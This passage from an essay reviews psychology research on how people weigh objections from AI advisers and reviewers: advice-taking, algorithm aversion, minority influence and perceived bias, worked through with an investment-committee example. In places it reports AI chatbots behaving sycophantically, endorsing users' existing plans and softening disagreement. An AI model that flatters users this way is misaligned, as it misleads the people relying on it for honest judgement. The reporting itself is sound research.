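In 1995, Sniezek and Buckley introduced the standard method for studying advice. One person, the judge, makes an estimate, receives an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a yes-or-no version with AI advisers. Participants read a profile of someone, make a prediction and rate their confidence. They then read an AI system's prediction and explanation before answering again. An adviser in such an experiment usually speaks once and cannot insist, so the method leaves out the persistence that Moscovici considered essential to minority influence.

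The usual finding is that people take too little advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, put the typical movement at 30 to 35 per cent of the distance to the advice, when people would generally be more accurate if they went halfway. The reason for going halfway is statistical. Suppose that the judge and the adviser are equally accurate, and that their errors are independent and average out to zero. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the variance of the final estimate's error is

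[(1 − w)² + w²] × σ²

where σ² is the variance of each person's own errors. This is smallest when w is 0.5, which halves the variance. At a weight of 0.3 the variance is 0.58σ², so a judge who moves only 30 per cent of the way still gets 84 per cent of the possible improvement. When the adviser is the more accurate of the two, the best weight is above one half, as the thesis chapter *Context of advice* explains.

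Psychologists call this underweighting "egocentric discounting". Kostopoulou (2026), in *Advice taking in medical decision making*, calls it one of the most consistent findings in the field and uses it to explore why clinicians often prefer their own judgement to a statistical algorithm. Another chapter of the same thesis, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, argues that discounting may be a sensible habit outside the laboratory, where trusting the wrong person can have serious consequences. An executive who gives an AI objection a weight of 0.3 is not necessarily prejudiced against machines, because she might give a colleague's objection the same weight.

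### Aversion, appreciation and what came after

The best-known comparison of human and machine advisers is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). People chose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. This is a problem for a permanent AI reviewer, because its users will eventually see it make mistakes. But a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts.

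Many later writers cited the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg and colleagues point out that its participants chose the algorithm more often than a human forecast when they had not seen the algorithm perform. In their own first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" and guessed again. They moved 45 per cent of the way towards the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30 per cent if they thought it came from other people. Logg's team asked researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, and the researchers expected the opposite.

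Two of Logg's other findings are less favourable to AI oversight. People's preference for algorithms weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, as they must when an AI objects to their judgement. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. People in charge of important decisions are usually experienced, so they may resemble those professionals.

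More recent reviews find that people's attitudes to AI vary with the circumstances. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, combined 440 effects from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI (d = −0.21). It concludes that the aversion depends heavily on context, is changing fast and is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covered 163 studies. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, the meta-analysis proposes that people prefer AI only if they think that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not call for personal treatment. A finance director might accept that software forecasts sales better than he does but still resist its advice on acquisitions because he considers each one unique.

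The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no clear preference when they were only evaluating it. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Committee members' stated opinions of an AI reviewer may therefore overstate how willing they will be to act on its objections.

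An experiment from November 2026 found an even wider gap between opinion and behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some did so with another person, and the rest received no advice. People rated the AI as much more trustworthy (d = 0.92) and convincing (d = 0.91) than the human advisers. But average donations did not differ reliably between any of the groups. They were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice.

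This was hardly a test of dissent, because the AI endorsed what people were already planning in 87 per cent of chats, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers, and never challenged anyone outright. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it did not always suggest an amount, and when it did, the average was £36.70. People had little chance to give weight to the AI's disagreement because it had already toned that disagreement down.

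When an AI adviser supplies its own figure, people seem to use it about as much as a human expert's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated that people making forecasts gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI system and 0.55 each to a personal AI and a human expert. The margins of error are too wide to rank the three advisers.

### Counting dots and interpreting pictures

If people treat AI dissent as advice, its influence should depend on the task. *Social influences in the digital era* (Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini, 2022) tested this by showing people two made-up answers side by side, one attributed to an AI and the other to a human.

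In the first study, 156 people saw images of white dots for seven seconds each and estimated how many dots each contained. The numbers ranged from 138 to 288. Participants then saw the images again, along with one estimate from an AI and one from a human, and gave a new answer. One of the two estimates was 15 per cent too high and the other was 15 per cent too low, with the AI's being the high one for about half of the participants. The new answers were closer to the AI's estimate, differing from it by an average of 26 per cent of the participant's own figure, compared with 31 per cent for the human's (d = 0.20).

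The second study used pictures from the card game Dixit, which have no correct interpretation. The AI and the human each proposed a concept, such as "serenity" or "freedom", and 102 people marked which fitted better on an 11-point scale with one concept at each end. This time they leaned slightly towards the human (d = 0.23). The average answer was about a quarter of a point from the middle.

Both effects are small, but they run in opposite directions, which is hard to explain if people simply respond more strongly or less strongly to machines than to humans. Perceived competence explains it better, at least for the dots, where 121 of the 156 participants thought the AI was the more accurate source. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found a related pattern in three experiments, where people relied more on algorithms than on other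 people's answers as the task became harder.

Buying a company involves both kinds of question. People may give the reviewer's doubts about a sales forecast more weight than a colleague's, but give it less weight than a colleague when it doubts that the two firms' staff will get along.

Riva's first study is also relevant to recognising conversion. At the end, participants estimated the dots again without seeing anyone else's answers. Their estimates had risen by 35 dots since the start if the AI had guessed high, and by 16 if it had guessed low. This private change outlasted the AI's presence, as Moscovici would expect with a minority. But there was no minority here, and participants may just have believed the AI. A lasting private shift towards an AI dissenter would therefore support Moscovici only if researchers could rule out ordinary trust in its accuracy.

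### When ignoring an objection is correct

People who treat objections as advice should sometimes reject most of them. Suppose that an executive makes the wrong decision in 10 per cent of cases. An AI oversight system flags 80 per cent of the errors, but it also flags 10 per cent of the sound decisions. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged decision is wrong is

(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

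If the system instead flags 30 per cent of sound decisions, it catches just as many errors, but the chance that a flagged decision is wrong falls to 23 per cent. The table shows the results for 1,000 decisions.

| | System flags 10% of sound decisions | System flags 30% of sound decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Sound decisions flagged | 90 | 270 |
| All flags | 170 | 350 |
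| Chance that a flagged decision is wrong | 47% | 23% |

The selective reviewer described earlier did much better, at 73 per cent, mainly because 40 per cent of the purchases it reviewed were bad. An objection should therefore carry less weight when the people in charge already make good decisions.

Whether to reverse a flagged decision also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If dropping a sound decision is as harmful as letting an error stand, the executive should reverse only when the chance of error is above 50 per cent. She would then be right to overrule every flag from either system, unless she had other evidence about the case. If letting an error stand is three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 25 per cent, and she should accept every flag from the first system and none from the second. To someone reading a log of her decisions, she would look stubborn in one case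 and obedient in the other, although she reasoned the same way in both.

Overruling a flag is different from not reading it. Even a flag from the second system means the chance of error is 23 per cent rather than 10, which could easily justify spending ten minutes on the file.

By the same arithmetic, if a second, independent check that is as accurate as the first also flags the decision, the chance that the decision is wrong rises from 47 to 88 per cent. But if the same software checks the same papers again, it will probably repeat any mistake it made the first time, so its second flag adds almost no evidence. This fits Lee and Lee's experiment, where nearly all the movement towards a lone AI dissenter came in the first round.

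This defence of people who ignore objections assumes that they ignore the right ones. If an executive knows that about 80 of the second system's 350 flags are correct and accepts 80 at random, she will catch only about 18 errors. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, find that people do not distinguish correct AI advice from incorrect advice well enough. They compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and accepts or rejects it, with one in which a person and an AI judge the case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. The second arrangement was more accurate in every dataset. A company could copy it by sending contested decisions to someone who did not make them, instead of asking the executive to judge an objection to her own decision.

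### The same argument under different labels

The view also implies that a good argument should work even if it doesn't come from a human. The cleanest test is to keep the message constant and change only what people believe about its author.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that chance could explain. But the team deliberately chose issues on which few people held firm views, so the result may not apply to an executive who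 has just made a decision and holds a firm view on it.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, in which 955 people each described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against it in a short chat. Some people thought they were talking to an AI and others thought they were talking to an "expert", but this made no reliable difference. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by about 5. This is good evidence that an AI system can change people's minds by contradicting them, even when they know it is an AI.

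The comparison with a human source is less reliable, because only 45 per cent of the people in the "expert" group clearly wrote about their partner as a human, and 21 per cent suspected an AI. Boissin's team found no sign that these suspicions explained the result. In an interview in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin cautions that the source of an argument may still matter in other settings.

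The AI label did matter in a later experiment. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 debate COVID-19 conspiracy theories with people who were critical of the vaccine. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when people thought they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were talking to a journalist, a student or a trainee social worker. It rose by about 1 point in a control group that discussed the fire service. The researchers had expected the AI label to help, since people might feel less judged by a machine.

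The gap may be overstated, because Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. If doubters are also harder to persuade, removing them would make the human label seem more persuasive than it is. The people removed were initially about as confident in their theories as those who stayed, which makes this bias less likely but does not rule it out. Ballot's team suggests that labels matter more for health because the subject is personal, and that people may have become warier of chatbots since Boissin's study. An executive's own decision is also personal, so the newer result may be the better guide to AI oversight.

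Both experiments show that arguments can have an effect without a human source, but their results differ on how much of the effect is lost. A loss would not refute the advice view, because people may reasonably give less weight to a source they consider less reliable, and Ballot's participants saw the AI as less neutral. But if defenders of the view explain every effect of a label as a judgement of reliability, no experiment with labels could count against it.

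### What research on advice leaves out

Repeating the same evidence is a better test, and the result counts somewhat against the view. If people weighed only the evidence, they would respond equally to one AI agent and to three making identical arguments. In Song and colleagues' experiment, three agents shifted participants' opinions more than one did.

The view also leaves open whether an objection makes people think more broadly. Nemeth measured this, but advice researchers rarely do. They usually ask people the same question before and after giving advice and measure how much the answer changes. The recent experiments offer only slight evidence about broader thinking. Maier and colleagues found that people asked the AI more factual and ethical questions than they asked human advisers, but this AI mostly agreed with them. Boissin and colleagues found that people used a slightly narrower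 vocabulary when they thought they were arguing with an AI, but this may reflect how people write to chatbots more than how they think.

This gap affects what a company should do with the second system in the example, which raises 270 false alarms in every 1,000 decisions. If objections are only advice, the false alarms waste time, and the company should adjust the system to raise fewer. If Nemeth's claim extends to AI, some false alarms might lead an executive to notice a problem the system missed.

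## Whether people credit a machine with conviction

An executive who gets a false alarm may learn nothing from it unless something about the source makes her think again. One explanation for why human dissenters make people think again is that people respond to conviction. When a dissenter holds firm under pressure, listeners infer that he really believes his position. They begin to doubt their own view, so they re-examine the issue.

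Moscovici's account of conversion has much the same steps. The process could fail at any of them when the dissenter is an AI system.

### What dissent costs

Persistence is informative only if a less convinced dissenter would have given up. Suppose a director objects to a purchase, and the committee thinks it equally likely that he is convinced or merely uneasy. Objecting three times annoys colleagues and could harm his career, so say that a convinced director would do it 80 per cent of the time and an uneasy one 10 per cent. After the third objection, the chance that he is convinced is

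(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89

An AI reviewer doesn't risk rejection or its job by objecting. If it repeats an objection 95 per cent of the time, whether its case is strong or marginal, the same calculation gives a 0.5 probability that the case is strong, which was the committee's starting estimate. But if it dropped its marginal objections and repeated only the strong ones, its persistence would be as informative as the director's. Risk matters here because it makes people drop marginal objections, and software could do that for other reasons.

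*No guts, no glory* (Baron and Bellman, 2006) tested whether dissenters are more persuasive when they visibly suffer for their position. People read the transcript of a jury in which four members argued for conviction and two for acquittal. In both studies, the two dissenters persuaded readers more if they faced harassment, on both obvious and subtle measures.

This supports the idea that people respond to courage, but not that courage makes them think harder. In some cases harassment helped the dissenters only when their arguments were weak, and closer scrutiny should have exposed that weakness. Readers may have accepted courage in place of good reasons, or sided with the victims. The second study also included a transcript in which every juror argued for acquittal, and comparisons with it gave no sign that people process a minority's message more carefully than a majority's. If courage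 mainly makes weak arguments more persuasive, a company loses little by having a reviewer that cannot show courage.

A dissenter's courage can also help others resist a majority. In *Modelling courage*, Nemeth and Chiles (1988) had people judge blue slides in groups of four. In some groups one member called the slides green every time, in others one member did so inconsistently, and in the rest nobody dissented. Participants then judged red slides while a majority kept calling them orange. Those who had heard either kind of dissenter conformed much less than those who had heard none, and those who had heard the consistent one hardly conformed at all.

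Participants had apparently learned from the dissenter that a person can disagree with everyone else. They had learned nothing useful about the red slides, because the dissenter had been wrong, and about a different colour. Even the inconsistent dissenter helped, so a dissenter may not need to show strong conviction to have this effect.

It is unclear whether a machine with nothing to lose can set such an example. Ballot found that people conformed less when a software agent dissented, but the agent dissented on the same question they were answering. Nemeth and Chiles's participants stayed independent on a new question, where they had no ally. Researchers could repeat Nemeth and Chiles's experiment with software as the first dissenter. A company could similarly check whether members who have watched the AI reviewer keep disagreeing with the chair become more willing to do so themselves at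 meetings without it.

### How much mind people see in a machine

People infer conviction only when they credit the source with some agency, meaning beliefs, intentions and the ability to choose what it says. Participants readily attributed agency to the confederate who chose the head seat, but surveys suggest that people attribute much less to AI.

Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people in the United States to rate a selection of 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems. The researchers defined agency more narrowly, as the capacity to plan, work towards goals and exercise self-control. Participants rated every AI system higher on agency than inanimate objects. But they rated the highest-scoring system, Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, roughly level with a chicken.

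Participants also rated each entity's capacity for pain and pleasure, and ChatGPT scored about the same as a rock. Most people would not call a source brave if they thought nothing could hurt it. Ratings of moral responsibility were higher. A self-driving Tesla scored about the same as a chimpanzee, though lower than a corporation. People can apparently hold a machine responsible for harm without thinking it feels anything.

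Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked about beliefs more directly in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. For their first survey, in November 2024, 470 adults without specialist knowledge of AI rated from 1 to 7 how far language models possess 40 mental capacities. The average was 4.60 for a "cognitive" group of capacities that included reasoning, remembering and knowing things, but 1.75 for an "emotional" group that included having intentions, holding beliefs and having free will.

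People therefore seem to think that a language model knows things but hardly believes anything. The figure of 1.75 is an average for the whole group, so the rating for beliefs alone may be higher. Still, a committee with these views might consider the AI reviewer's objection well informed without crediting the reviewer with any conviction.

People might credit the reviewer with slightly more conviction if a company presented it as a colleague, but they might also trust it less. Before giving their ratings, some of Chen and Kim's participants watched a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video raised the average "emotional" rating to 2.15, still near the bottom of the scale, against 1.62 for everyone else. But people who saw it trusted the models' output less than people who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

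The team repeated the experiment with 604 people in August 2025 and again found that the companion video raised the ratings. This time participants also answered factual questions with the help of a model's responses, some of which contradicted themselves. Those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on the self-contradictory responses. So people can see AI as a machine and still pay attention to what it writes.

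No AI system disagreed with anyone in either survey. In the matching game described earlier, people were less willing to adopt a description they thought an AI had written, but the researchers did not ask whether they thought the AI meant it. An experiment to test whether perceived conviction matters would have to vary how much conviction people see in a system, keep its objections the same, and then measure what people think about. Both surveys date from 2025 or earlier, and people may see more agency in systems that do more on their own.

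### Explaining the disagreement away

Even a dissenter who seems convinced will not make people doubt themselves if they can explain the disagreement another way. *Compliance, conversion and the Asch paradigm* (Mugny, 1984) showed this with a version of Asch's line task. Participants received a consistently wrong answer, supposedly given by either 88 or 12 per cent of students. Butera and colleagues report that the majority changed people's open answers but had no indirect influence, and the minority did the reverse.

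The experimenter first told other participants that the experiment was about optical illusions, showed them lines that seemed to differ in length, and used a ruler to prove that the lines were equal. Among these participants, the majority had both open and indirect influence, and the minority had neither. Participants could decide that an illusion had fooled the minority, so they no longer had a reason to check its answer. When most students disagreed with them, they could decide that they themselves had been fooled. Mugny had only 120 participants across all the conditions, so the exact pattern is somewhat uncertain.

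People can explain away an AI system's objections in a similar way. Many know that language models hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements, so a committee member can attribute an objection to a hallucination or a malfunction before looking at the sales forecast. If Mugny's result carries over, the AI reviewer would lose its hidden influence as well as open agreement, but this is an inference from a study of people judging lines.

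The reviewer may do better than Mugny's minority. It gives reasons for its objections, and if the two disappointing purchases it mentions really happened, a member will find it harder to say that it made everything up. Members who think software forecasts better than they do might also suspect their own judgement, as Mugny's participants did in response to the majority.

People can also explain dissent away by attributing it to the dissenter's character. Mugny and Pérez (1991), in *The social psychology of minority influence*, call this "psychologization" and review experiments on it. Researchers told participants that personality shapes how people write, then asked them to infer the personality of a text's authors. This substantially reduced a minority's influence and sometimes prevented conversion, but did not have this effect on majorities. In one experiment, the reduction lasted at least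 two weeks.

"It only objects because it's an AI" is the same kind of explanation. But Mugny and Pérez think psychologization works because people who see a minority as rigid or unbalanced fear that agreeing with it means they may be like that too. A finance director who agrees with an AI is unlikely to worry about resembling it. If Mugny and Pérez are right, this kind of explanation should reduce an AI dissenter's influence less than a human's.

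One of their experiments is consistent with this. Participants read a text in favour of foreigners, written by either a minority of their own nationality or a foreign minority. Looking for the writers' personality traits reduced the influence of the fellow nationals to the level of the foreign minority, but did not reduce the foreign minority's influence. An AI reviewer may likewise start with less influence and so have less to lose.

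People can also reject an objection without attributing it to the objector's character. In an experiment by Pérez, Mugny and Moscovici (1986), which Mugny and Pérez describe, participants read a strongly pro-abortion text. Some had first picked out the pro-abortion claims that young people supposedly considered invalid and unreasonable. Three weeks later, minorities whose claims had been dismissed in this way had still influenced participants' views on contraception. The results across the eight conditions were complicated, but they suggest that dismissing a minority's claims is less effective at preventing later influence than attributing them to the minority's character.

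If this applies to AI, a committee that argues with the reviewer and overrules it may change more in the long run than one that blames a glitch. A company could require members to answer an objection on its merits before discussing whether the system is reliable. Nobody has tested this, but the rule would be useful anyway, because some objections that look like glitches will be right.

People may also doubt themselves if they think they dismissed someone unfairly. Butera and colleagues describe experiments in which Tormala, DeSensi and Petty (2007) told students that either 86 or 14 per cent of their peers supported a proposed university policy. Students given the lower figure agreed with the policy less, but they were also less certain of their attitudes. Certainty fell among those who thought they had resisted the policy only because few others supported it, and who considered this a bad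 reason. These students were later easier to persuade.

Many people would consider "it's only an AI" a good reason to ignore dissent. The senior who told Lee and colleagues about ignoring the AI's messages for this reason showed no sign of embarrassment. People who feel entitled to dismiss a machine should stay certain of their views, so its dissent would not have a delayed influence on them by this route. Dismissing a system this way becomes harder to defend as it builds a good record, so an AI reviewer might gain this kind of influence over time.

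### An outsider at the table

According to self-categorization theory, people expect to agree only with those they see as similar to themselves. Disagreement within their own group makes them uncertain, but they can attribute an outsider's disagreement to that person being an outsider.

David and Turner tested this in two studies published in 1996, which Butera and colleagues summarise. David and Turner presented a message as coming from either the participants' own side of an issue or the other side. People strongly rejected messages from the other side, in public and in private, both immediately and after a delay. A minority on their own side influenced them more in private and after a delay than in public and immediately, as Moscovici had described.

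In 1999, David and Turner kept the minority the same, a group of extreme feminists, and varied whether participants thought about differences within their own group or about other groups. The feminists were likely to seem like outsiders in the first condition and insiders in the second, and they had delayed influence mainly in the second. This is good evidence that perceived membership matters, because the message did not change.

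If only insiders can create doubt, an AI reviewer is at a serious disadvantage. It might do somewhat better if members saw it as the company's own system and compared it with a rival bidder's advisers. People have rated computers on their own team more favourably, but this doesn't show that those computers could change their minds.

Other experiments contradict David and Turner. In the study of Spanish schoolgirls mentioned earlier, a minority in favour of legalising abortion had more influence when it came from outside the girls' group. In Baron and Bellman's second study, it made almost no difference whether the dissenting jurors were insiders or outsiders.

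Butera and colleagues suggest that the results depend on how much agreeing threatens people's identity. An insider has more influence when the threat is small. An outsider has more influence when agreeing would associate people with something their group looks down on, because they can consider an outsider's view without wondering how it reflects on them.

On the investment committee, a human colleague should therefore have more influence than the AI reviewer in an ordinary disagreement about numbers. The reviewer's chances of influencing the committee should be better if doubting the purchase would make a member look timid or disloyal to the chief executive. These predictions go well beyond the experiments, whose outsiders were all human. People may not think of software as belonging to a group at all.

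### Whether a machine is easier to hear

Defenders of AI reviewers can reply that the reviewers' lack of a perceived mind is an advantage, because a dissenter's personality often makes dissent harder to accept. People who concede a point to a colleague may feel they have lost status to a rival, but software has no ego or status.

Butera and colleagues report that on tests of ability, competent people resist an equally competent source because it threatens their own sense of competence. They become more open to influence when something reduces the threat. An experienced finance director might find it less threatening to learn of a mistake from software than from an ambitious deputy. But he might find the software more threatening if he fears it will replace him.

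Personnaz and Guillon (1985) studied what people pay attention to when somebody disagrees with them. In their experiment, also described by Butera and colleagues, participants in favour of abortion debated with confederates who opposed it. Either one participant faced three confederates or three participants faced one. The researchers then played back a recording and asked participants what they had been thinking and feeling. As the discussion went on, the negative reactions of people facing a lone dissenter became more about the arguments and less about their relationship with the dissenter. The reverse was true of people facing a majority. People have even less of a relationship with an AI dissenter to think about, which might leave more attention for the arguments.

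*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) cites earlier research in which people were easier for AI to influence because they expected it to be more objective and more often correct than humans. In the experiment on charitable giving, Maier and colleagues found that people trusted the AI adviser more than human ones. Only 64 per cent of those with a human adviser believed it was human, but the difference in trust remained when the researchers excluded the rest. This AI rarely disagreed with anybody, though, so people may not keep trusting an AI that repeatedly objects to a purchase they want to make.

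The health experiment by Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues is a more direct test because the AI contested people's beliefs. The AI label made it less persuasive in that experiment.

Even if people listen to a machine because they consider it objective, Nemeth's claim may not apply, since her theory relies on people assuming that the dissenter is wrong. The committee might then reject the purchase because of the reviewer's doubts about the sales forecast, without anyone noticing that the main supplier can walk away.

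## Whose interests a machine's objection seems to serve

The finance director may care less about whether the AI reviewer believes its objection than about who gains from it. People tend to give a message less weight when self-interest would explain it, which psychologists call discounting. They also tend to give more weight to a speaker who argues against his own interests, because he is hard to accuse of self-interest.

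### Speakers with something to gain

Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes a 1966 study in which Walster, Aronson and Abrahams gave people an argument about how much power prosecutors should have. Some people thought it came from a prosecutor, others from a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for giving prosecutors less power, but he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement. His low standing was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

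Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978) distinguished two reasons people may distrust a speaker. The speaker may have a distorted picture of the facts (knowledge bias), or may know the facts but be unwilling to report them honestly (reporting bias). Their participants read a politician's speech against industrial pollution. The speech was more persuasive if the politician had a pro-business background or audience, since either would have led readers to expect the opposite speech. An AI reviewer can arouse both suspicions, because its training data may be skewed and the people who set it up may want it to find fault.

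Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, worked out how people correct for bias. In five experiments, people judged the value of used cars from estimates by sources who had examined them. The sources differed in mechanical expertise, and each was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or neutral. Bias had more effect when the source was an expert. Birnbaum and Stegner explained this with a model in which people first shift a biased source's estimate to allow for the bias, and then weight the shifted estimate mainly by expertise. In the terms used earlier for advice, this gives

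final estimate = first estimate + w × (advice − suspected bias − first estimate)

where w is the weight that the source's expertise earns. Suppose that a committee member puts the chance of a loss at 40 per cent, the reviewer puts it at 60, and the member suspects that the vendor has made the system overstate risks by 8 points. The table shows where the member ends up.

| Weight for expertise (w) | Final estimate without suspicion | Final estimate with suspicion |
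|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 45 | 43 |
| 0.75 | 55 | 49 |

With a mediocre reviewer, the suspicion lowers the member's estimate of the chance of a loss by two points and doesn't change any votes. With a very good one, it lowers the estimate by six points, enough that a member who votes against any purchase with more than a 50 per cent chance of a loss now votes for this one. Managers' suspicion of the vendor's motives therefore does more harm when the company has bought a more accurate system. The example also shows a problem with the weight of advice as a measure. In the first row it falls from 0.25 to 0.15, which looks like lower trust in the system's competence, although the member's view of its competence hasn't changed.

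This fits the view that people treat AI dissent as advice. It also fits the devil's advocate view, because an assigned role can explain an objection even if the objection is wrong. But if discounting is the whole problem with devil's advocates, a reviewer that chooses its own targets should largely avoid that problem. The advocate in Nemeth's experiment who was known to believe her case should have largely avoided it too, but she did not.

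#### Minorities with a personal stake

Maass, Clark and Haberkorn (1982) studied discounting in minority influence by comparing "single" minorities, who differ from the majority only in their opinion, with "double" minorities, who also belong to a different social group. Conservative men discussed abortion with dissenters who took the liberal side. Male dissenters had more influence than female ones, whom the men saw as having a greater personal stake.

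The women were also outsiders in a group of men, so the experiment can't show how much of their disadvantage came from their perceived stake. An AI reviewer is an outsider too, but it has no personal stake. It may do as well as a single minority if the women's disadvantage came from their perceived stake, but it would start with the same disadvantage if theirs came from being outsiders.

A suspicious listener might also stop thinking about what the dissenter is saying. Moskowitz (1996), in *The Mediational Effects of Attributions and Information-Processing in Minority Social-Influence*, found that people who explained a minority's behaviour favourably were more influenced by its message than people who explained it unfavourably. They were also more likely to work through the message systematically, which accounted for the difference in influence. So, at least with human minorities, people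 who think badly of a dissenter's reasons seem to give the dissent less of the careful thought that Moscovici expected.

Moskowitz concludes that a minority doesn't have to rely on consistency alone to get people's attention, because members of the majority can also set themselves the goal of judging its message on the details. A committee could adopt that goal for an AI reviewer's objections, whatever it thought of the vendor.

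### A dissenter without a career

The AI reviewer won't be promoted if the purchase fails, and it has no allies on the committee. Zakary Tormala, a marketing professor at Stanford, expected people to see AI this way. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, he says people believe AI has no intent to persuade, no inherent bias and access to a lot of information.

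Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 2,116 people. In each experiment, everyone read the same message opposing their own position, and only the supposed source varied. When the message was about universal healthcare, people rated ChatGPT as less biased than an expert on the subject (4.21 against 5.06), less intent on persuading them (5.26 against 6.54) and more informative. In later experiments, people said they were more receptive to a message about vaccination from an AI model than from a social media influencer, and to one about gun control from an AI model than from an advocacy group. The gun control message also left them with slightly warmer feelings towards the other side.

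This is the best evidence that an AI dissenter can benefit from seeming impartial, but the comparisons favour the AI. Influencers and advocacy groups work to persuade people, so almost any source would look disinterested beside them. A finance director would be comparing the AI reviewer with a colleague. Lu and colleagues also mostly measured how receptive people felt, and describe their evidence of attitude change as preliminary. Gallegos and colleagues did measure attitude change, and found that an AI label made their policy messages no more persuasive than a human label did. Inattention can't explain that result, since about 95 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it.

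People also seem to see a machine as less impartial once it disagrees with them in conversation. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either sided with them or challenged their beliefs. People considered the chatbots that sided with them unbiased and the ones that challenged them highly biased. If committee members react the same way, they will see the reviewer as neutral until it objects.

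In open comments from another experiment, however, 7 per cent of people in the sycophantic condition and 8 per cent in the non-sycophantic one described the AI as objective or unbiased (*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 2025). That difference could easily be chance. But a model that isn't sycophantic need not disagree with anyone, and most people who thought the AI was objective may not have written that down.

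The challenging chatbots made people's views less extreme and less certain even though they looked biased. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Depolarization Through Conversations With AI*, likewise found that chatbots reduced polarisation by opposing people's most polarised political views. A company that asked its managers whether the reviewer was fair might therefore conclude that the reviewer had failed when it was having some effect.

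#### Why the results on neutrality conflict

In the health experiment by Ballot and colleagues, the AI label roughly halved the effect of a debate about COVID-19 conspiracy theories. People considered their debate partner less neutral when they thought it was an AI (d = −0.52), and they felt slightly more threatened in their freedom and self-image. Perceived neutrality statistically accounted for about 3.9 points of the roughly 5.9-point gap between the labels, and neither perceived threat reliably accounted for any of it.

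This is the opposite of what Lu's team found. One likely reason is that Ballot's supposed students, journalists and social workers had no obvious stake in vaccines. The conversations were also personal and interactive, and the experiment used a newer model at a time when people may have been warier of chatbots. Lu's experiments used ChatGPT, Bard and PaLM 2, and Google has long since replaced the last two.

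Ballot's team measured neutrality after the debate, so people may have called the AI biased because it had failed to convince them, rather than the reverse. In the same data, among people who knew they were debating an AI, the amount of agency they saw in it was unrelated to how far their beliefs moved (r = 0.02). Whether a machine seems to have convictions may matter less than whether it seems fair. That would favour the advice view over the view that an AI dissenter acts like a human one, but the evidence is only a correlation among 185 people.

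### The people behind the machine

A machine with no interests of its own can still serve somebody else's. Committee members might suspect that the vendor wants the system to find problems so that it seems worth its price, that the chief executive installed it to monitor them, or that the legal department wants a record showing that somebody raised the risks.

The closest test of such suspicions used politics. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception that they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, tried to correct it over three rounds. Before the chat, a quarter of the participants saw no warning and a quarter read that AI systems in general may be biased. Another quarter read that the model's training data leaned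 towards the party they opposed. The rest read a similar warning with true facts about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. (Altman has given money to both sides, so the researchers could do this for everyone.)

| Warning before the chat | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
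| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, plus facts about the chief executive | 0.86 | 28% |

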